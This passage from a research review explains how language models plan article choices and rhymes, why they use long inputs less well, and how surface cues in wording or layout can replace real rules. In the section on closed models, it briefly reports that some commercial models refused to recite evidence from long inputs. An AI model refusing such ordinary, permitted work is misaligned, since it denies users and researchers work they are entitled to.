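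Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Kallini shuffled tokens, and the tokenizer splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so a shuffle could scatter a word's pieces across the sentence. Ziv and colleagues split text only at spaces, which keeps words whole. Their marker was also the same for every verb, so the model had to learn where to put it but not how to make it agree with the subject.

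Other replies dispute what the experiments could show even if the results held. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that models learn many impossible languages easily, and attributes the difficulty of the rest to randomness or complexity. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that Kallini's ranking of languages by degree of impossibility has no linguistic basis. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) argues that a preference for real languages is unsurprising because people designed these models to learn such languages.

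More recently, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that models learn impossible languages less well. There is fairly good evidence that random or very scattered word order is hard for GPT-2 to learn. It is still unclear whether a rule based on counting is harder for it to learn than a rule based on phrases that spans the same distance.

### Choosing "a" or "an" before the next word exists

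The English indefinite article is "an" before a vowel sound and "a" elsewhere. The choice depends on the sound of the next word rather than its spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". Only the word immediately after the article matters, so we write "an accountant" but "a good accountant". This rule is easy to apply when editing a finished text, but a left-to-right model has to choose the article before it has produced the word that determines it.

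One way to do this is to add up probabilities. Suppose an article is certain to come next, and let $P(w\mid c)$ be the probability that $w$ will be the word after it. If $V$ is the set of words that begin with a vowel sound, then

$$P(\text{an}\mid c)=\sum_{w\in V}P(w\mid c)$$

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", and the possible nouns are "accountant" with a probability of 0.6, "bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "auditor" with 0.1. The model should give "an" a probability of 0.7, the combined probability of "accountant" and "auditor". If it writes "a", it can still follow the rule by continuing with "bookkeeper". So a text in which every article is correct doesn't show that the model predicted each noun before writing the article. It may have written the article without predicting the noun, then picked a noun that fit.

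To separate these possibilities, Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, each pointing to a specific noun. Of these nouns, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". A model that always answered "a" would therefore be right 77% of the time, so the researchers report recall, the share of cases requiring a given article in which the model predicts it:

| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" |
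|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | Above 80% | 0%, since they always predict "a" |
| 4 and 8 billion | Above 80% | In between, rising with size |
| 14 billion | Above 80% | Above 80% |

Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures. When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the smallest models produced the expected noun in more than 60% of cases. When they supplied the wrong article, the best models still produced that noun 30% to 40% of the time, giving phrases like "a accountant". The article limits which noun comes next, but models can still break the rule when a particular noun is strongly expected.

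### Features for a word not yet written

Hanna and Ameisen say that a model engages in latent planning if it internally represents a later word and this representation has two effects. It must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that suit it (backward planning). After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but this representation doesn't cause it to write "is" next, so the example doesn't meet the second requirement.

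To look for such representations, they used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate the part of a layer that processes each position on its own. It takes that part's input $h$ and computes

$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \tilde h'=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\tilde h'$ approximates the part's output and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. The vector $z$ has 163,840 entries, called features, nearly all of them zero for any given input. Training encourages each feature to respond to a single concept, which makes features easier to interpret than the network's original activations.

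In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", before the article, and activated other features that raise the score of "an". The researchers then searched for similar features automatically. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either raised the score of the expected noun or responded to texts containing that noun.

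The researchers tested these features in two ways. Where a model had chosen correctly, they set the features to zero, which lowered the probability of "an" when "an" was right. Where a model had chosen wrongly, they multiplied the features by five, which greatly raised the probability of "an". This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so those models apparently had part of the mechanism. These two models had far fewer active planning features when they failed than when they succeeded. As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing those occasionally did harm, but amplifying them didn't help.

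Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a". The models seem to use "a" by default and switch to "an" only when there is evidence that a vowel is coming. Neither article is the default in the written rule, but "a" is much more common in English text.

### Ruling out a direct effect

A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature directly raises the score of "an". The two words often occur together, so the feature's output might point partly towards "an". Combined with a general tendency to produce an article, that would be enough to get the right answer without any intermediate step.

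To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again while holding all other features at their original values. If, for example, the "accountant" feature added 0.2 to the score of "an" directly and another 2 by activating a "say an" feature, freezing the "say an" feature would leave only the 0.2. The measured effects became much smaller. Zeroing the planning features did less harm, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped, so most of their influence must pass through intermediate features.

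The model might still be treating "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen think this unlikely because they found similar features in the "is" and "are" test, where "is 1 dog" is hardly a fixed unit. When they amplified planning features in the middle of unrelated stories, the expected noun often appeared, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. These features therefore seem to affect the article mainly when the sentence already needs one.

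The mechanism is less general than the grammatical rule. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, recall of the feminine "la" never exceeded 60%, and the models had few planning features. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, similar to "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". Replacing the planning features for one noun with those for another changed the measure word as intended in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest, but the test used only ten sentences.

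### Does next-token training reward planning?

A language model is trained to predict the next token, but because later positions can attend to earlier ones, training also adjusts the computation at each position to reduce the loss at later positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained models without this effect, so that each position learned only from its own prediction.

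On an artificial task that required preparing for later tokens, the altered model did much worse than the ordinary one. In one version, its loss was 1.03, compared with 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. On natural text, the difference was small for models the size of GPT-2 and grew with scale. Small models apparently compute what they need for the next token, and later positions reuse the results.

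The choice of article doesn't require preparation in this sense. Expecting "accountant" helps the model predict "an" as the next token, so training on that token already reinforces the expectation. This may be why article choice is one of the clearest cases of latent planning. Rhyme is different, because the end of a line usually does little to help predict its beginning.

### Rhymes

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with a line ending in "starving rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This is still the best-known evidence that a model can plan a whole line around its last word.

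Hanna and Ameisen also looked for forward planning in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. The researchers then intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and amplifying those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence that they plan ahead.

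The evidence for backward planning was weaker. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, but they didn't suit the new rhyme any better. With the new rhyme's features still amplified, the models reached that rhyme equally often from the original words and from the changed ones. There were signs of planning over shorter distances, such as a "night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". But when the researchers amplified features like this in stories, at most 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the feature's word and had a suitable phrase leading up to it.

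Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met their criteria for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes didn't, even within one answer.

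### Where a rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where a model keeps information about a rhyme while it writes the second line of a couplet. The model might store the rhyme at the line break or retrieve it from the last word of the first line when needed. They tested 14 models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, and in the largest models they did so clearly better than probes at the next word. To see whether the models used this information, the researchers patched activations between lines with different endings. For example, they took activations from "a sudden sense of fear" and inserted them into "a sudden sense of fright", and the model continued with "and hoped that someone would appear". These are the shares of second lines that took the new rhyme in the largest model of each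 family:

| Model | Activations replaced at the last word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. In that model, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. The other 13 models use the last word throughout, even though a probe can find the rhyme at the line break.

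The test used only five pairs of lines, so the percentages are rough. It also doesn't show that Gemma plans in Hanna and Ameisen's full sense, because a model could store a rhyme at the line break without choosing the words of the next line to lead up to it. Most of these models don't need to store the rhyme early, since the word it must match is still in the context. But a model can't wait to decide on the next noun or adjective when it chooses between "a" and "an", because the choice depends on how that word begins.

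### A formal rule and a trained model compared

Trained models often produce the same output as a grammatical rule, but the experiments reveal differences in what determines that output:

| | Formal rule | Trained left-to-right model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The specified context, such as a vowel sound after the article | Anything in the left context that changes the prediction, including signs of which noun is coming |
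| Reach | Set by the rule: the next word for "an", the subject for a verb | Set by attention and training; nouns in between caused errors in early models |
| Exceptions | Only those written into the rule | Can occur anywhere, as in "a accountant" or "there are 1 dog" |
| Certainty | Applies or doesn't apply | A probability, which earlier sentences can shift |
| Word frequency | Makes no difference | Favours the common form; small Qwen-3 models always chose "a" |
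| Unseen cases | Covers any new word that fits the description | Often extends to nonsense sentences, but less reliably to longer strings or less familiar languages |

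## Why do models use long inputs less well than short ones?

A language model's answer often changes with the amount of irrelevant text around the question, whereas a formal rule gives the same result however much irrelevant text surrounds the symbols it rewrites. The model's accuracy can fall as the prompt grows, even if the added text has nothing to do with the question and the prompt stays well below the model's maximum length.

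Models may use long inputs less well for four reasons. Suppose a model is asked about an 80-page contract, and the answer is in a clause on page 40. The model may fail to find the clause. It may use the first and last pages well but not the middle. Similar clauses on other pages may mislead it. Or the length alone may make it reason worse, even when it has found the clause and the other pages are blank. Real documents combine all four, so researchers use artificial prompts to separate them.

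### Finding the evidence

Researchers usually test how well a model finds information in a long input by using the hidden-sentence test that Wu and colleagues used, called "needle in a haystack". High scores on such tests don't guarantee that a model can find everything. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, report that models with nearly perfect scores on standard retrieval tests failed in some basic cases, but could handle them when the prompt led them through enough intermediate steps.

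### The middle of a long prompt

In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave models questions together with several documents. The models used information in the middle of the input less than information at the beginning or end, so a graph of accuracy against the information's position is U-shaped. Researchers call this effect "lost in the middle".

Many later retrieval tests vary the position of the answer, but tests of reasoning seldom do. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, built one that does. They put a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long prompt and filled the rest with other maths problems and their solutions, maths problems without solutions, or unrelated news and Wikipedia text. These are the percentages of correct answers at about 64,000 tokens, first with the problem at the end and then with it in the middle:

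| Model | Solved problems | Unsolved problems | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94 → 0 | 92 → 4 | 90 → 58 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 → 8 | 98 → 4 | 98 → 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 → 56 | 82 → 34 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 → 98 | 98 → 76 | 98 → 96 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98 → 92 | 96 → 60 | 98 → 96 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 → 68 | 84 → 30 | not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 50 | not reported |
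| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 82 | not reported |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 → 96 | 98 → 64 | not reported |

In unrelated text, position made almost no difference for three of the five models tested. The largest drops in performance occurred only when other maths problems surrounded the right one. The four newer models, at the bottom of the table, mostly handled solved problems but not unsolved ones.

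Many of the errors seem to occur because the model solves the wrong problem. Across the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. At the end position, 22% did, probably mostly by coincidence, since the answers are small whole numbers. In 8,000-token prompts with solved problems, all of Qwen's wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to the last problem in the prompt. The experiment therefore measures the effects of position and distraction together, and Zhang and colleagues accept that interference from similar questions might describe some of the results equally well.

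They also tried repeating the problem, in prompts of 8,000 tokens with the most harmful filler for each model:

| Model | End | Middle | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90 | 4 | 4 | 94 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98 | 22 | 70 | 98 |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94 | 40 | 92 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 72 | 96 |

For all nine models, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought accuracy within 4 points of accuracy with the problem only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, this worked for two of the four models tested, while Qwen and GLM-4.7-FlashX stayed 10 and 12 points below. A copy at the end brings the problem closer, repeats it and makes it stand out, so any of these changes could help. Kimi also improved when the second copy was in the middle and neither copy was at the end, which suggests that repetition can be enough to raise accuracy.

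Each percentage comes from only 50 problems, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. On multiple-choice science questions, all nine models did worse in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen's drop was statistically significant.

### The same evidence in a longer prompt

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, a different team from the one behind the persuasion score, made the evidence as easy to find as possible:

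1. Split a short problem into evidence and a question. In one task, the evidence is a list of 50 variables with their values, and the question asks for the sum of three of them.
2. Put the evidence at the very beginning, then filler, then the question. The first filler was a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham.
3. In a separate run, ask the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word. A single difference counts as a failure.
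4. Ask the model to solve the problem without reciting anything.

They used this procedure with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama recited 97.0% of exam questions perfectly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Mistral recited 99% of the lists of variables, but its accuracy on the sums fell from 68% to 2%. Recitation also got worse in some tests, falling from 100% to 83% for Llama on the lists and by 28.9 points for Mistral on the exam questions.

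The essays might still distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. They then tried masking the filler from attention, so that the model could use only the evidence and the question. In a further test, they put the blank space before the evidence, leaving the evidence right next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with 30,000 tokens of filler:

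| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Blank space | Masked filler | Blank space before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96–97% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama, school maths | 86–88% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama, exam questions | 63% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama, coding | 57% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral, sums | 66–68% | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
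| Mistral, school maths | 64–71% | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54% | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral, coding | 35% | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

Filling the input with essays lowered accuracy more than filling it with blank space in all eight rows, so distraction accounts for part of the loss. Moving the evidence next to the question reduced the loss in seven of the eight rows, so the distance between them matters too. Even with the evidence next to the question, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points.

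The harm from masked filler is the most surprising result, because the model can take no information from the filler. Both models use rotary encoding, which reflects only relative distance, so the only change from the short prompt is that the evidence and the question are 30,000 positions further apart. Blank space before the evidence doesn't change this distance, but it adds tokens that can absorb attention. Du and colleagues describe both results as effects of length itself, but they are probably two different effects. Masked filler placed before the evidence would not increase the distance or absorb attention, so it should do little or no harm, but they report no test of this.

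Exact recitation is also a weaker test of retrieval than it appears, because induction heads can continue a passage once the model has begun to recite it. To add three variables out of 50, the model has to find each one directly, which reciting them in order doesn't test. A model could therefore recite the list perfectly and still pick out the wrong values when solving the problem.

In at least one example, though, the model clearly failed after retrieving the evidence. The input contained three facts (x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46), followed by 25,000 spaces and a question about x3. The model restated the facts and worked out that x2 equals 100, but then replied that x3 could not be determined because the value of x2 was missing.

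### Mixed results for closed models

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with blank space between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at every length. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths, 3.1 on coding and 1.0 on exam questions. Gemini lost 3.9 points on exam questions and 1.8 on coding, but gained 6.2 on school maths.

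The results for the third model, Claude, are less reliable. The paper calls it Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 in another, and gives identical figures for sums and coding. One of the two rows is presumably an error, probably the one for sums, because the starting score of 90.2% fits the coding test, where it would mean 148 of 164 problems.

Claude's accuracy on exam questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the replies probably didn't name an option. That could be a problem with answer format rather than reasoning. The researchers didn't test recitation in the closed models, partly because these sometimes refused to recite from long inputs, so the results don't establish that retrieval was perfect.

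### Less checking after irrelevant text

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put text from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level maths problems and found that five models then wrote less reasoning before they answered. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 14% less and lost 2.5 points of accuracy, while gpt-oss-120b wrote 51% less and lost 9.8 points. The other three models fell in between, and those that shortened their reasoning more lost more accuracy. The pattern was less regular on science questions, where Gemini wrote 16% less without losing accuracy.

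The models apparently identified the plays as irrelevant. When Qwen3-32B mentioned them in its reasoning, it briefly dismissed them. Most of the reduction in text came at the end of the reasoning, where the model would normally check its work. With the plays in the prompt, Qwen3-32B wrote 12% less text before its first candidate answer and 36% less after it.

Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the plays used as filler made the model stop reasoning early. They took nearly complete reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without filler, 26% with 128 tokens of filler and 46% with 16,000. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must come from the filler.

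Irrelevant text can therefore make a model stop checking its answer sooner. This probably explains only some of the lost accuracy, because the extra checks that the researchers forced the model to make were also less effective with the filler present. It also can't explain the exam results for Llama and Mistral, since those models were instructed to give only the right option's number.

### Reciting the evidence before answering

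If extra text makes a model perform worse even when it can recite the evidence, removing that text should help. Du and colleagues tested this with two prompts. They first gave the model the whole input and asked it to copy out the relevant passages. They then started a new conversation containing only those passages and the question.

This method raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7% when the prompt contained 26,250 tokens of essays. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays, so a shorter input isn't the only reason the method works. GPT-4o gained less. Its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% on questions about a collection of documents totalling 32,000 tokens, and stayed at 88.2% on an easier set of questions at 128,000 tokens.

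If the model leaves out a necessary passage in the first step of this remedy, the second prompt can't recover it. Du and colleagues say they didn't report results for open models on the document questions because poor retrieval made the method worse than asking directly.

Selecting passages is especially risky when the evidence is spread throughout a document. *LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with questions about court cases, company reports, game records and computer code. On a sample of 645 questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 26.3% when given as much of the text as it could accept. It scored 24.7% when given only the 128 passages that a search program found most similar to the question, and 12.3% when given only four.

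### Do models use the middle at all?

LooGLE v2 also contains evidence that seems to contradict "lost in the middle". When a document was too long, its evaluation kept the beginning and end and cut out the middle. As the limit increased from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, restoring more of the middle, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 16.0% to 24.2%. The score would not have risen if the model had ignored the middle.

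But the results are compatible. Cutting out the middle removes any evidence it contains, so restoring it can help even a model that uses this evidence poorly. The test shows that including the middle is better than omitting it, while Liu and Zhang compared the middle with other positions.

The same benchmark also shows how much accuracy models lose on long documents. On questions about company finances, GPT-4.1 scored 93.3% when it received only the necessary figures and formulas, but 70.8% with the full reports. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 97.0% to 41.5%, though it could accept only 64,000 tokens and so received shortened reports. The paper's text describes the short versions as harder, but its figures show they were easier for most models and tasks. The comparison can't identify the cause of the loss, because supplying only the necessary figures shortens the input, removes distracting material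 and eliminates the need to search, all at once.

Overall scores on long-context benchmarks are even harder to interpret. GPT-4.1's average on LooGLE v2 was 59.2%, the highest of the ten models in the main comparison, but some of the questions would be difficult even in a short text. *100-LongBench* (2025) argues that most such benchmarks don't separate a model's ability with long inputs from its general ability.

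Developers' own results provide little evidence of how well their models use long inputs. On 10 May 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked the official documents for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. None of the main results tables included any of seven well-known families of long-context tests, although all four included coding tests such as SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSeek published a score of 51.5 on LongBench-V2, but only for the base model. The experiments described here include no models from the second half of 2026, so they may not reflect how the newest systems handle long inputs.

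### Where the position effect might come from

One explanation is the structure of the network. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that left-to-right transformers favour the beginning and end even before training. Suppose each position divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier positions. In a text of three tokens, the last position then receives a third of its information from each token. In the second layer, it again averages all three positions, but the other two now contain information about the first token as well. The first token's share becomes

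$$\frac13\left(1+\frac12+\frac13\right)\approx 0.61$$

while the second token has 0.28 and the third 0.11. More layers increase the first token's advantage.

The end of the input also has an advantage, because each layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. If, for example, half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the old vector, the middle token has the smallest share after two layers, at 24%, compared with 32% for the first token and 44% for the last.

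*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes position encoding in a similar analysis and also finds that the combined effect is often U-shaped. But training changes where heads attend, so these calculations describe a starting point and don't show how much of the bias remains after training. Several of Zhang's models did equally well in the middle and at the end of unrelated text.

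Rotary encoding could cause difficulty at long distances. For one pair of entries in a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the contribution to the attention score is

$$s_{ij}=\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\big(\phi-\theta(i-j)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two before rotation and $\theta$ is the rotation per position. Suppose $\phi$ is 0 and $\theta$ is 0.0001 radians. The cosine is 0.995 at a distance of 1,000 tokens but −0.99 at 30,000, so a match that raised the score at the shorter distance lowers it at the longer one. Real heads combine many such pairs with different values of $\theta$, and training can teach a head to handle long distances if it has enough examples.

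Such examples are scarce. A text of $n$ tokens contains $n-d$ pairs of tokens that are $d$ positions apart. In a text of 8,000 tokens, 7,900 pairs are 100 positions apart, but only 100 are 7,900 positions apart. Most texts are shorter than this, and ordinary prediction rarely requires distant text. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the loss of accuracy to this imbalance, and their results with masked filler fit that explanation. But they tested only finished models, so they can't separate the effect of the encoding from that of the training data. Separating them would require training otherwise identical models with different encodings or different amounts of long text.

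Another paper called *Lost in the Middle* (2025) did vary what models had to learn. Training on tasks that required long-term recall favored the beginning of the input, and training on tasks that mostly required recent information favored the end. Training on both together produced the U shape. This is direct evidence that training demands can create a position effect, but it doesn't explain why accuracy also falls when the evidence stays next to the question and only the blank space before it grows.

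## What happens when familiar wording carries an unfamiliar meaning?

Certain words and sentence forms usually go with certain answers in a model's training text. When the same wording appears where that link doesn't hold, the model may still give the usual answer. A difference between the text a model was trained on and the text it is used on is called a distribution shift. Very long inputs are one such shift, but it can also happen within a single ordinary sentence. (Text written to mislead a model is a matter for the next section.)

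### How a cue can replace the rule

A spurious correlation is a cue that predicted the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. Researchers have studied these cues most in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model that answers "yes" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis gets the first pair right and the second wrong.

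McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often this shortcut works in MNLI, a standard collection with 392,702 training pairs. They then built a test called HANS, in which it works exactly half the time. These are the pairs with complete word overlap:

| Source of the pairs | Second sentence follows | Doesn't follow | Accuracy of always answering "follows" |
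|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI training set | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| HANS, cases that fit the shortcut | 5,000 | 0 | 100% |
| HANS, cases that break it | 0 | 5,000 | 0% |

Training on MNLI does little to correct this shortcut. The 261 exceptions make up less than 0.07% of the training set, so getting all of them wrong barely affects the average loss. In 133 of them, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could get those right with a second shortcut based on negation. Test questions from the same source contain a similar proportion of exceptions, so they don't expose the problem either.

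BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored about 84% on MNLI's own test set but far below the chance level of 50% on the HANS cases where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer. For example, it always treated "The judge called the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer called the judge". Online workers also found HANS fairly hard, but they were about equally accurate when the second sentence followed from the first (75%) and when it didn't (77%).

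BERT does well on subject–verb agreement, so it can probably tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, and adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to it largely fixed the problem without lowering BERT's MNLI score. But when they left some sentence types out of the added examples, the improvement didn't always carry over to those types. BERT then scored 0% on passive sentences whose conclusion does follow, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another, probably after being trained on many passives whose conclusion doesn't follow.

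A more recent method, *UNMASK* (2026), searches for such cues automatically and trains the classifier to rely on them less. It raised BERT's accuracy on the word-overlap exceptions from 9.5% to 54.3%, but that is only about chance, and results varied widely between runs.

### Do larger models still benefit from such cues?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from inference questions, which makes many of them difficult or impossible for people to answer. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy that remained:

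$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{altered}}-c}{s_{\text{full}}-c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is one third in this task. For example, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on the full MNLI questions and had an $R$ of 63, so it still answered about 68% of them correctly without nouns.

The systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a set of questions people wrote to fool strong models. Model size made little difference. On MNLI, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70%.

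The models might have remembered MNLI from their training text, so the researchers also tested 368 new questions. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on questions written in MNLI's style than on questions written without its known cues. This advantage reversed when the researchers removed function words, which include cues such as "not". This is good evidence that a model can guess from the cues alone, but it doesn't show that a model relies on them when it has the whole sentence.

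The exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, which would be consistent with reasoning making it less dependent on the cues. But this is one model tested on 400 questions per collection, and its accuracy on the full MNLI questions was 71.8%, lower than most other systems.

Newer models also seem to depend less on word overlap. In *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 65.6% overall to 55.1% on the questions that a word-overlap rule gets wrong. GPT-5.5's falls from 88.8% to 83.2%. Those questions may be harder for other reasons, so the drops are rough upper limits on the effect of relying on word overlap.

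Reasoning also helps when a sentence's structure is hard to follow. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Turning on reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 15.6% to 60.8% on hard questions about implausible sentences at the sixth level of complexity.

### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

A cue can also be the grammatical form of a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same sequence of parts of speech, and Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give an example of a model that answers "France" to both. To find out whether models learn to associate such patterns with subject areas, they created the association themselves:

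1. Take facts from Wikipedia in 17 areas, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work.
2. Give each area a single sentence pattern of its own, with wording that doesn't reveal the area.
3. Fine-tune OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples.
4. Have the models complete facts using the pattern of the right area and then that of another area, with five kinds of wording.

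The table gives accuracy for the instruction-following version of OLMo-2 13B. The examples come from the "country" area. The place name goes before the words shown, except in the paraphrase, where it goes after them.

| Wording | Example | Own area's pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training words | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
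| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same pattern | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase, different pattern | "a fundamental association exists between" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing the training words with synonyms or antonyms hardly mattered as long as the pattern belonged to the right area. Using another area's pattern cut accuracy by more than half, even with words the model had seen in training. But accuracy was low when the words were random, so the pattern wasn't enough by itself.

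Accuracy on paraphrases in the right area rose with model size, from 0.53 at 1 billion parameters to 0.84 at 13 billion. But size didn't reduce the damage from another area's pattern, which lowered accuracy on the exact training words by 0.51, 0.41 and 0.54 in the three models, from smallest to largest.

The design probably exaggerates the problem. The wording is deliberately vague, so the pattern is one of the few clues to which fact the sentence is about, and it makes sense for a model to use it. In one test, the model had to complete "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". It answered "England", which counted as wrong because the expected answer was "London". The antonyms are also imperfect, since things that "lack a superficial detachment" are arguably still connected.

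Ordinary training text has more than one pattern per area, and results for off-the-shelf models are less uniform. Shaib and colleagues tested four of them on classifying the sentiment of short posts. When the instructions were reworded with synonyms, accuracy was lower outside the supposed home area than inside it for OLMo-2-7B (0.48 versus 0.85), GPT-4o-mini (0.44 versus 1.00) and GPT-4o (0.36 versus 0.69), but the same for Llama 4 Maverick (0.33). Llama 4 Maverick's score also barely changed on an inference task, from 0.84 to 0.81.

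These drops are hard to interpret because the researchers couldn't observe which patterns went with which areas in training. Instead, for each question, they counted a pattern as belonging to the home area if the model answered correctly with the pattern's exact wording, and as foreign if it didn't. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a synonymous one, so some drop is likely even if the model has learned no link between patterns and areas. OLMo-2 is also the only one of the four models known to have trained on these tasks.

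Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied sentence patterns within each area of the training data, but they didn't test this remedy. They also didn't test any reasoning models.

### Changes of layout

Even the layout of a prompt can affect the answer. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Sclar and colleagues found that small formatting changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread was 56 points, but the typical spread was much smaller, with a median of 6.4 points across 53 tasks. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between the examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by 30 points.

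Prompt wording can distort comparisons between models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 20 models on 39 tasks in which rewording the prompts changed both the models' scores and their rankings.

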